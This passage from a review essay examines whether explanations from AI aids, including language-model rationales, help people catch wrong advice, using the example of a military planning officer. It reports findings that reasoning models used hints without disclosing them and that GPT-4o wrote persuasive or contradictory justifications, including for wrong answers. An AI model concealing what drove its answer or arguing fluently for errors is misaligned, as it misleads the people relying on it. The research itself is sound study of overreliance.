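In the experiments above, explanations mostly made people more willing to accept advice, whether good or bad. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found a different problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula with all its weights, such as how much each extra bathroom added to the price, while others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

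Ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula's predictions for them were much too high. People who could see a formula that used two facts were best at guessing what it would predict. On the ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people did, although it was more accurate than they were. On the unusual apartments, people who saw the weights corrected the error less than people who saw only the prediction.

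Showing people the formula's weights therefore did not make them rely on it more when that would have helped, and it made errors harder to catch. People became worse at telling good predictions from bad ones. If they had simply become more willing to accept advice, they would have moved closer to the formula on every apartment. The researchers suspected information overload, with people too busy with the weights to notice the odd layout. To test this, they added a note telling some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between seeing the weights and not seeing them essentially disappeared.

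In another experiment, people estimated the price before they saw the formula. Those who could see the weights then corrected the errors better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd layout. This suggests that a screen full of weighted criteria could draw a planning officer's attention away from the plan itself.

*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several forms of explanation in a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. Despite this, people finished faster, often decided more accurately and did not find the task more work. Accuracy can still rise if people accept more of the right advice, and accepting wrong advice does little harm in a game.

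### Car prices and an AI that was right half the time

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, investigated why explanations backfire. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone answered first, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. For 102 of them, the advice came with a display of how much each feature of the car had influenced it. The AI had been 98% accurate in tests, so the researchers altered the data to make it wrong half the time. Participants received no feedback.

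On average, people corrected 0.6 of their own wrong answers after seeing right advice and gave up 1.0 right answers after seeing wrong advice, so the advice did them more harm than good. Matschak and colleagues report that people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and that people who held either belief more strongly tended to follow more wrong advice. When the analysis controlled for those beliefs, people who found the AI more transparent tended to follow less wrong advice. The researchers conclude that explanations both help and harm.

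The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the researchers randomly assigned explanations but only measured how transparent people found the AI. Someone inclined to trust software might rate the AI as clear and competent and also follow its advice, without any of these causing the others. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, but it shows little difference. Based on the published correlations, people with explanations gave up about 0.3 more right answers out of 12 than people without them, and corrected about 0.1 more wrong ones. With 200 participants, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

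When Matschak and colleagues count all the routes by which transparency might act, its association with following wrong advice (0.173) is almost the same as with following right advice (0.174). These totals don't support their claim that transparency also does more to make people follow wrong advice than right advice. They fit a lower threshold for accepting advice of either kind, as in the hotel reviews, which needs no separate explanation for wrong advice.

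### What the pooled results conceal

Two meta-analyses have combined the results of many experiments on how explanations affect performance. One of them, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found that people with an explained AI outperformed people working alone, but did no better than people who saw the AI's predictions without explanations. This supports Bansal and colleagues' suspicion that the early successes had come from the AI's advice rather than its explanations.

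Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to fall short in decision-making tasks and did better in tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to outperform people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference.

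These results are consistent with explanations having an effect, because both meta-analyses pooled overall performance. The same rise in acceptance can improve accuracy when the aid is reliable and reduce it when the aid is unreliable. An average over such experiments could show little or no effect even though people's behaviour changed in the same way each time.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of participants suggests. Hundreds of people judged the beer reviews, but they all saw the same eight wrong answers from the AI. The LSAT questions included seven wrong answers, and the apartment experiments had two badly overpriced homes. Adding participants lets researchers measure the effect of explanations more precisely for those mistakes, but not for others. The choice of mistakes matters, because in the book reviews, where the AI's errors happened to be easy to see, explanations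 had the opposite effect on reliance on wrong advice.

Despite these gaps, the evidence is fairly strong that these kinds of explanations often make people accept more wrong advice and seldom make them better at spotting it. The effect appeared with linear classifiers, decision trees and neural networks, in tasks from hotel reviews to loans. It is not universal, and its size is uncertain because few experimenters published separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice.

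### What online participants and low stakes cannot show

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar work for small sums. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correct review, plus a bonus for reaching 90%, which nobody could earn just by following the AI. Each review took around 17 seconds. People with so little to lose may sensibly decide that checking an explanation isn't worth the effort, and Vasconcelos and colleagues later found that people use explanations more when a correct answer pays better. If so, an officer, with more at stake, would accept a bad plan less often than these experiments suggest.

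Other features of the experiments probably make people look more careful than they would be at work. The aids were wrong in 13% to 50% of cases, so participants saw mistakes often, and in several experiments they were told the right answer after every question or during practice. An officer reviewing plans from very reliable software would have neither advantage. Participants also had only one task at a time, unlike Skitka's students, who had to work a joystick and watch gauges. These experiments don't show which set of differences matters more.

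The tasks also gave people no way to check anything beyond the screen. A participant who doubted the AI's verdict on a hotel review could only reread the review. An officer who learns from an explanation which tanker a plan depends on can call the tanker squadron, and the experiments could not measure how useful such a check is.

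## Experiments with rationales written by language models

The paragraph that recommends the northern route to the planning officer is the kind of text a language model writes. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are software trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Results for highlighted words and rules may not hold for this prose, because a written rationale can add an argument to what is already on the screen, which a highlight cannot do.

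### How a rationale differs from a highlight

Highlights have at least some connection to the calculation behind an answer. A language model can write a paragraph supporting any answer, and that paragraph may have no connection to how the answer was calculated.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, show how loosely a model's explanation can be connected to its prediction. They described a high-school student to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to predict whether the student would pass a class. It predicted a pass whichever style of explanation they requested. In the persuasive style, it wrote that the student would do well "despite having parents with only high school education". In the propaganda style, it presented the same schooling as evidence of "a family background that values education". The parents'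 schooling can hardly have been both a handicap and an advantage, so at least one of the explanations misdescribes how it affected the prediction, if it did at all. Across 58 students, changing the style changed only three predictions.

Language models' rationales are just as fluent when the answer is wrong. To prepare material for an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o which answer to defend, and half the time they gave it the wrong one. It made a case for each answer, and its explanations resembled what it wrote when they simply asked the question. Kim and colleagues think training is partly responsible. Developers tune these models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. This training rewards text that readers like, even if it doesn't help them find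 a mistake.

People can also find prose more convincing than the same information in another form. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Martens and colleagues, who had a language model turn technical explanations of another model's decisions, such as lists of feature weights, into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing about nine times in ten. The stories helped them understand that model's reasoning but did not change how often they agreed with its decisions.

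Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), treats being faithful and seeming plausible as separate qualities of an explanation. The difference is easy to forget with reasoning models, because the long chain of working they write before answering looks like a record of how they reached the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether the working is such a record by adding hints about the answer to questions. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their working.

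Most readers have no way to notice such an omission. Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine believed that at least some of its responses described how it had reached its answer. Only three, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

### Neutral, persuasive and extreme wording

Marusich works at the US Army's research laboratory, but the experiment used 320 members of the public recruited online. Half predicted whether students would pass a class, and the other half judged whether people in US census data earned more than about $108,000 a year in today's money. GPT-4o was right about roughly 68% of the students and 74% of the people in the census data.

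Each participant judged 20 cases and learnt after every one whether they had been right. A quarter of them saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage them to read it. The researchers asked GPT-4o for one of three styles:

- a plain explanation of its prediction, which they called neutral
- a brief explanation in a persuasive style
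- a brief explanation in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

The neutral explanations had a neutral tone but still made a case for one answer. One gave a 28-year-old woman's managerial job, degree and investment gains as reasons to think she earned more than the threshold. It included the fact that she worked only 28 hours a week, but added that bonuses and stock options could make up for it. A planning tool that simply asks a language model to explain its recommendation would probably get similar text, so the neutral condition is the most relevant one for an officer.

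The neutral explanations increased reliance the most, although the researchers had predicted in advance that more persuasive wording would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly above the level for predictions alone, though the increase with the persuasive ones was close to significant. Reliance was lower still with the propaganda, which described the same woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants may not have found this convincing. Neutral wording was evidently enough to make people more compliant, so a rule against pushy wording would not have removed the effect.

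Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Each condition produced about 1,600 decisions, which was enough to detect a large difference but possibly not one of two or three percentage points.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because when an aid is right about 70% of the time and people follow it more often, their accuracy stays the same only if acceptance of wrong predictions rises by 2.3 percentage points for every point that acceptance of right ones rises.

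Marusich and colleagues found something like this when they separated the results for right and wrong predictions. With explanations, acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some cases more. People who saw predictions alone were best at telling the two apart. The explanations therefore seem to have lowered both the acceptance threshold and d′. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing that reliance rose and accuracy did not. They present it in a graph, without a statistical test, and label it exploratory. This is weak evidence on its own, but it is a good reason to run another experiment.

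Two other exploratory results are consistent with this. About 30% of the people who saw predictions alone and 31% of those given neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those given persuasive explanations and 24% of those given propaganda, although these differences could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide after reading the propaganda, even though timing started only when the whole text had appeared. An officer with a few minutes to review a plan would lose some of that time to the delay.

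### Testing the claim "persuasive but not informative"

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a smaller experiment but drew a bolder conclusion, one firmer than their published figures support. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, they conclude that reasoning traces and supporting rationales are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. DARPA and the US Office of Naval Research helped to fund the work, and a military buyer might take it as a reason to demand two-sided explanations.

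The researchers wanted to study people who could follow an explanation but could not check the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, four of them correct. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

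Each of the five conditions had 25 people. The first group saw only the answer, the second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw the answer with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth group read a rationale that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after the researchers told it to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth read V3's reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

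| What people saw | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Supporting rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The values of d′ and c are calculated from the published acceptance rates. With the traces, acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points, while acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. Persuasion alone would have raised both. Measured by d′, the traces were as informative as the two-sided explanations, and overall accuracy was 60.4% with both. Even the supporting rationale had a higher d′ than the answer alone.

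Palod and colleagues also write that, compared with the answer alone, only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. But the summary also did both, by smaller margins.

One problem is that Palod and colleagues' claim about "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, conflicts with their table. They say that traces and supporting rationales significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. But in the table, people who saw only the answer had the highest false trust, at 47.3%, and every kind of explanation lowered it. They attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in all five conditions had limited knowledge.

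However, none of the differences in d′ is reliable, so the opposite conclusion would be just as unsafe. Each percentage in the table rests on about 100 judgements, because 25 people each judged four right and four wrong answers. Chance can easily move such a percentage by ten points in either direction, and the difference between two of them by 14. The largest difference in acceptance of wrong answers is 11 points, between the supporting rationale and the two-sided explanation. Chance could also produce a difference of about 0.5 in d′, and the largest in the table is about 0.4. If anything, these margins are too small, because they treat the judgements as independent when each person made several. The results section gives no significance tests.

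The best-supported effect is that traces and supporting rationales increased acceptance of right answers. Each increase would just reach statistical significance on its own, but not after correcting for the number of comparisons. The effect of supporting rationales on acceptance of wrong answers could be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18, so they could be a real help or do serious harm. Detecting the seven-point drop seen with two-sided explanations would have required about 180 people in each condition.

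After each problem, participants answered whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes to 83.0% of the supporting rationales and only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, although V3 wrote the rationales and had no part in producing the answers. People therefore felt they understood R1 best when they read another model's argument in its favour. An organisation that wanted faithful explanations, and chose them by asking users which ones made the software's reasoning clear, would wrongly pick the rationales.

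### Arguments for and against

Other evidence on two-sided explanations is mixed. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites an earlier fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues in which two-sided explanations reduced overreliance on a language model's wrong verdicts. That experiment was also small, with 16 people per condition, according to Kim and colleagues.

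*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) found a less encouraging pattern with common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The researchers took the accepted answer and a wrong answer to each of 100 questions, and had GPT-4o write separate arguments for and against each answer. People read one or both of the arguments about an answer, then rated its plausibility from 1 to 5. Five people rated each answer in each condition, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The arguments only described circumstances in which an answer would be more or less likely, and contained no new evidence.

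Arguments in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on questions about social situations and 0.45 points on general ones, but lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points respectively. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious makes people wonder why it needs defending.

Discrimination depends on the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers, which can be worked out from these averages.

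| Average gap between right and wrong answers | Social questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| Argument in favour | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Argument against | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both arguments | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument, including the two-sided kind, narrowed the gap, which a lower acceptance threshold alone would not have done. One weakness of the comparison is that the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters. The raters also judged plausibility rather than making decisions, and they lost nothing by giving an implausible answer a 3.

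Two-sided explanations may have looked better in the exam experiment because the participants knew so little about the questions. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones unaided, so arguments on both sides could do little harm to their judgement. People answering common-sense questions already had sound opinions, which a fluent argument for the other side could weaken. A planning officer is in both positions, with good judgement about routes and fuel but perhaps no idea which tankers are serviceable this morning.

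The quality of the case against a recommendation must matter too. Palod and colleagues give an example of such a case for a calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly. Its reasons why the answer might be wrong are mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a total, but they don't show whether R1 had made any of them. A planning tool could attach a similar list to every plan, warning that tankers may be unavailable and fuel estimates may be wrong, but officers would soon learn to skip it.

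### Contradictions, length and deception

Kim and colleagues' experiment is larger and gives a clearer picture of ordinary rationales. They asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them responses from a fictitious assistant called Theta, half of which were wrong. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Some of Theta's answers appeared alone, and others came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

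| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, as expected with questions chosen because most people get them wrong. Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. With sources, the increases were 6.5 and 8.7 points. Across the two conditions, the average increase was about nine points for right answers and seven for wrong ones. The 4.6-point rise could be due to chance, but the seven-point average rise probably isn't. On average, d′ hardly changed. These results fit the idea that explanations lowered people's threshold for accepting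 an answer and had little other effect. They are better evidence for "persuasive but not informative" than the experiment that produced the phrase.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. They accepted about 73% of wrong answers with no explanation, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect. But these contradictions arose by accident in only three of the twelve questions, and people might have doubted those three answers anyway.

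Contradictions help readers spot wrong answers, since none of the explanations for right answers contained one. Length and fluency are poor signs of accuracy, because a language model can write a long, fluent explanation for any answer, but people still respond to them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

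Steyvers and colleagues then adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. People's confidence came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling which answers were right. The wording was now informative because it depended on the model's confidence, which was related to accuracy. The experiments measured people's confidence in answers, so they don't show how many wrong answers people would have acted on.

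There is weak evidence of a similar signal in the reasoning traces. When Palod and colleagues' participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were less accurate with the traces they found helpful, at 55.8% against 66.7%. The published figures imply that about 45% of the helpful traces and 56% of the unhelpful ones led to wrong answers. With roughly 200 judgements, this difference could easily be chance, and people may have rated a trace as unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. If the pattern is real, a rambling, hard-to-follow trace may be a mild warning that the answer is wrong, and a tidy summary would remove that warning. Palod and colleagues note that the leading AI companies show users what appear to be summaries instead of full traces.

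Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Marusich and colleagues did not test this kind of deception, since their explanations always argued for what GPT-4o had actually predicted. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, though, the researchers had GPT-4o defend wrong answers, and readers had only the text and their own knowledge to judge by.

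### Evidence that people can check

Unlike explanations, links to sources helped people tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. When there were no explanations, links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and cut acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Adding an explanation undid most of the benefit for wrong answers.

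People opened the links about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. This difference may arise because careful people are more likely to open links. People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

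In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier and found no clear rise in overreliance. They asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The AI, a fairly small Chinese model called Qwen2.5-14B that anyone can run, had judged half the claims wrongly. Everyone saw the verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read one about why the AI was more or less certain. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

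| | Right verdicts used (H) | Wrong verdicts used (F) | d′ | People who opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether these were right or wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to overreliance when people have the evidence in front of them. The figures are compatible with that, but also with a modest increase. Each rate for wrong verdicts rests on about 280 judgements, so the four-point rise with explanations of the verdict could reflect anything from a four-point fall to a 12-point rise. The average increase of seven points in Kim and colleagues' experiment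 is well within that range. (Sun, one of the researchers, reprints the study as a chapter of the thesis, which therefore doesn't count as a second test.)

More notably, people did well in every group, with a d′ of about 1, far higher than any in the exam problems or the questions about surprising facts. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but access to the documents is a likely reason for the difference. All but three participants opened at least one document, and they cited the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen.

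However, the last column of the table is cause for concern, because people with explanations were much less likely to read everything. They seem to have used the explanation as a summary. This did no obvious harm here because the explanations drew on the documents, which people could still check. Several participants said that a mismatch between the explanation and the evidence had helped them spot the AI's error. But participants who trusted the AI more tended to rely more on its explanations and less on the evidence, so they would be less likely to find a crucial document that an explanation left out.

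The design also made caution easy, because participants could choose "do more research" without penalty and without offering a better answer. An officer who sends a plan back loses time and may have no alternative ready. The researchers chose this wording, and set a limit of five minutes per claim, after early trials in which people read the documents and ignored the AI. They also told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable, but an intelligence report may not be.

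### Which models wrote the text

Marusich, Kim, Palta and their colleagues used explanations written by GPT-4o. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B supplied the text for the exam and fact-checking experiments. All of these models are much less capable than the best ones available in late 2026.

Marusich and colleagues tried to find out whether that matters. They gave the same prompts to two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and ran automatic measures of sentiment and persuasiveness on the results. The neutral, persuasive and propaganda versions differed in much the same way as before, so the researchers don't expect people to react very differently. They did not test the new texts on people.

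Better models could make overreliance worse by giving people fewer clues that an answer is wrong. The explanations that made people suspicious in Kim and colleagues' experiment contained plain contradictions, and a stronger model would presumably make fewer of them when it is wrong. Errors would also be rarer than in these experiments, so people would have less reason to stay alert.

Better models could also write more useful explanations. A model that estimates its own uncertainty more accurately could express it in words, as in Steyvers and colleagues' adjusted texts. It could also give a specific reason against its own plan, such as that the maintenance report lists the tanker as grounded. An officer could check this, unlike a list of mistakes that any planner might make.

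## When explanations help people catch errors

Giving an officer a reason they can check helps them catch errors only if they check it. In most of the experiments with highlights and rationales, people seem to have checked little, and researchers have two main accounts of why.

On the competence-cue account, people take an explanation as a sign that the aid is competent. They accept the answer because it came with reasons, almost regardless of what the reasons are. Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews fits this account well, since even randomly highlighted words made people follow the AI more often.

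According to the effort account, people decide whether checking is worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues took this idea from behavioural economics, which studies how people weigh mental effort against reward. Someone may accept an explained error without being persuaded by the explanation, because they judged, perhaps without noticing, that checking wasn't likely to be worth the effort.

### When checking is worth the trouble

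In its simplest form, the effort account predicts that a person checks a recommendation when

(1 − p) × L > E.

Here p is the person's estimate of the probability that the recommendation is right, L is the loss a check would prevent if the recommendation is wrong, and E is the effort of checking, in the same units as L. This assumes that checking catches every error. If it catches only half, the left-hand side halves.

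Suppose a check takes three minutes. For an officer who thinks the aid is right 80% of the time, checking is worthwhile if a bad plan would do more harm than losing 15 minutes. If the officer thinks it is right 97% of the time, the threshold rises to 100 minutes. A lost aircraft matters far more than 100 minutes of staff time, so this officer should still check almost every plan. But the officer spends the three minutes now and for certain, while the loss is unlikely and would fall mostly on other people. An aid that is right 97% of the time also has a 40% chance of producing thirty sound plans in a row, and an officer who has checked all thirty and found no errors may well stop checking.

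An explanation can lower E by making errors easier to see. It can also raise p by making the aid seem competent, which makes checking look less worthwhile. Both accounts could therefore be true, but each on its own predicts a different number of wrong recommendations accepted.

| Change | Competence-cue account | Effort account |
|---|---|---|
| Add an explanation with no information in it | More accepted | No change |
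| Add an explanation that is as much work to check as the task itself | More accepted | No change |
| Add an explanation that makes errors easy to see | More accepted | Fewer accepted |
| Pay more for right answers | No change | Fewer accepted |

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effort account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four possible exits from a maze they could reach. An AI suggested an exit. The researchers had scripted it to be right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the error.

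The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 to 50 squares across. In another condition, the route appeared as written directions ("left, up, right"), which contain the same information but are tedious to trace. In a separate study, participants earned either one cent or fifty cents for each correct answer.

| Who accepted more wrong exits? | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, compared with highlighted route (small mazes) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
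| Answer only, compared with highlighted route (medium mazes) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Answer only, compared with highlighted route (large mazes) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions, compared with highlighted route (medium mazes) | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions, compared with highlighted route (large mazes) | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| One-cent reward, compared with fifty-cent reward (large mazes) | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

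A positive number means the group named first accepted more wrong exits. The numbers come from a statistical model and are not percentage points. They are probably log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong exit in the large mazes were nearly six times as high without the highlighted route as with it.

In the small mazes, the route made no clear difference. The effort account predicts this, because people could solve these mazes at a glance. But the interval is so wide that the route could have had a sizeable effect in either direction.

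An exploratory comparison found no difference between people who saw written directions and people who saw only the AI's answer. This result is the best evidence against the idea that explanations raise trust only by making the AI seem competent. If that were right, the written directions should have made people more trusting, because they look at least as thorough as a coloured line.

Higher pay made people more careful, but a clear explanation did more. In the study that varied the reward, the highlighted route had an estimated effect of 2.47, compared with 0.93 for multiplying the reward by fifty. In the last study, people could give up some of their pay to get the AI's explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. (A hundred credits were worth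 ten cents at most.)

One version coloured the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw it had about 45 chances to accept a wrong exit and never did. This suggests that people don't follow an aid when they can easily see that it is wrong. But software that can detect its own illegal step can usually avoid it, so a planning tool would need a separate program to mark the leg where an aircraft runs low on fuel.

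The main weakness of the maze studies is that the researchers paired every wrong answer with a visibly flawed explanation. Real aids often give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. The studies therefore show that people will use an explanation that makes errors easy to spot, but not that explanations usually do this. When an explanation is hard to check, its only effect may be to make the aid seem competent.

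### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) turns this into a general rule: an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the recommendation. A maze route helps in this way because a person can check it by following it, while finding one can take a long search.

A list of feature weights doesn't let a reader check whether a prediction is right. Suppose software predicts that a borrower will repay a loan, and shows that income counted for 40% of the prediction and age for 10%. The reader learns which factors the software used, but not whether this borrower will repay. The prediction may be right or wrong whether the weights look sensible or odd, so the reader still has to work out the answer from scratch.

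The same format of explanation can verify an answer in one task but not in another. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia verifies the answer. In a film review, a highlighted sentence praising the special effects doesn't verify that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision, since even an unfaithful explanation can prove the answer right.

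Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three, people did as well without the explanations. The split is clean, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld classified the studies. The evidence would be stronger if they had classified the explanations first and then predicted the results.

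Verification can also be one-sided. If a route goes through a wall, the route is bad, but the exit might still be reachable some other way. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three reachable exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A valid route to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, so they expect people would need to see the shortest route to all three.

### Which parts of a course of action an officer can verify

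A planning officer faces both of these maze problems. Checking whether a plan is feasible is like checking whether an exit is reachable, and checking whether it is the best plan is like finding the nearest exit. An explanation that fully settles whether a plan is feasible may not help the officer at all in comparing it with other plans.

| Part of the plan | What the explanation would have to show | How far an officer could verify it |
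|---|---|---|
| Fuel, range and timing | The figures for each leg beside the limits | Almost completely, if the inputs are right |
| Airspace and other fixed rules | The route drawn over the restricted areas | Almost completely |
| Tankers, bridges and units | Everything the plan depends on, with the source and date of each entry | If someone who knows is within reach |
| The claim that this plan is the best of three | The same figures for all three plans | Partly, since a better fourth plan may exist |
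| Enemy reactions and expected losses | The assumptions behind the forecast | Hardly at all before the event |
| How much risk an hour is worth | The choice that the software made | Not at all, because it is a judgement with no right answer |

A rationale such as "the northern route offers the best balance of speed and survivability" belongs in the last three rows and gives the officer nothing to check. A rationale such as "the plan needs one tanker on station at 0640, and the fleet status table from yesterday evening lists it as available" is much more useful, because the officer can work out from it what to ask and whom to ask.

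The parts that are easiest for people to verify are also the easiest for software to check. A well-built planning tool would reject a route that breaks a fuel limit before any officer saw it. The remaining errors would mostly be out-of-date facts, poor forecasts and doubtful priorities, and explanations help least with the last two. An experiment that plants only fuel errors would make explanations look more useful than they would be with such a tool.

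### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

A more recent experiment found that explanations from a language model helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave ten LSAT questions to 80 science and engineering students, 20 in each condition (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2026). ChatGPT-5 suggested the answers, and the researchers chose questions so that it was right on six and wrong on four.

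| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than the model alone, which was right 60% of the time. A wrong answer counted as "corrected" only if the student rejected it and then chose the right one. Some students may have rejected a wrong answer and then picked another wrong one, so the wrong-acceptance rate F was at most 52.5% with these explanations and at most 72.5% with the answer alone.

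Bansal and colleagues had failed to find this benefit with LSAT questions and short expert explanations. One possible reason for the benefit is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the passage on the screen. The students also had more incentive to check, because they earned 10 shekels (around three dollars) for every right answer, far more than participants earn in most online experiments.

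However, the result depends on four wrong answers and 20 people per condition. With 80 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the true gain in corrections could be anything from about five to 35 points, compared with the 20 points measured. That range would be wider if it allowed for each student having made several of the judgements. The paper also reports the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake. Repeating the study with more questions would be very useful.

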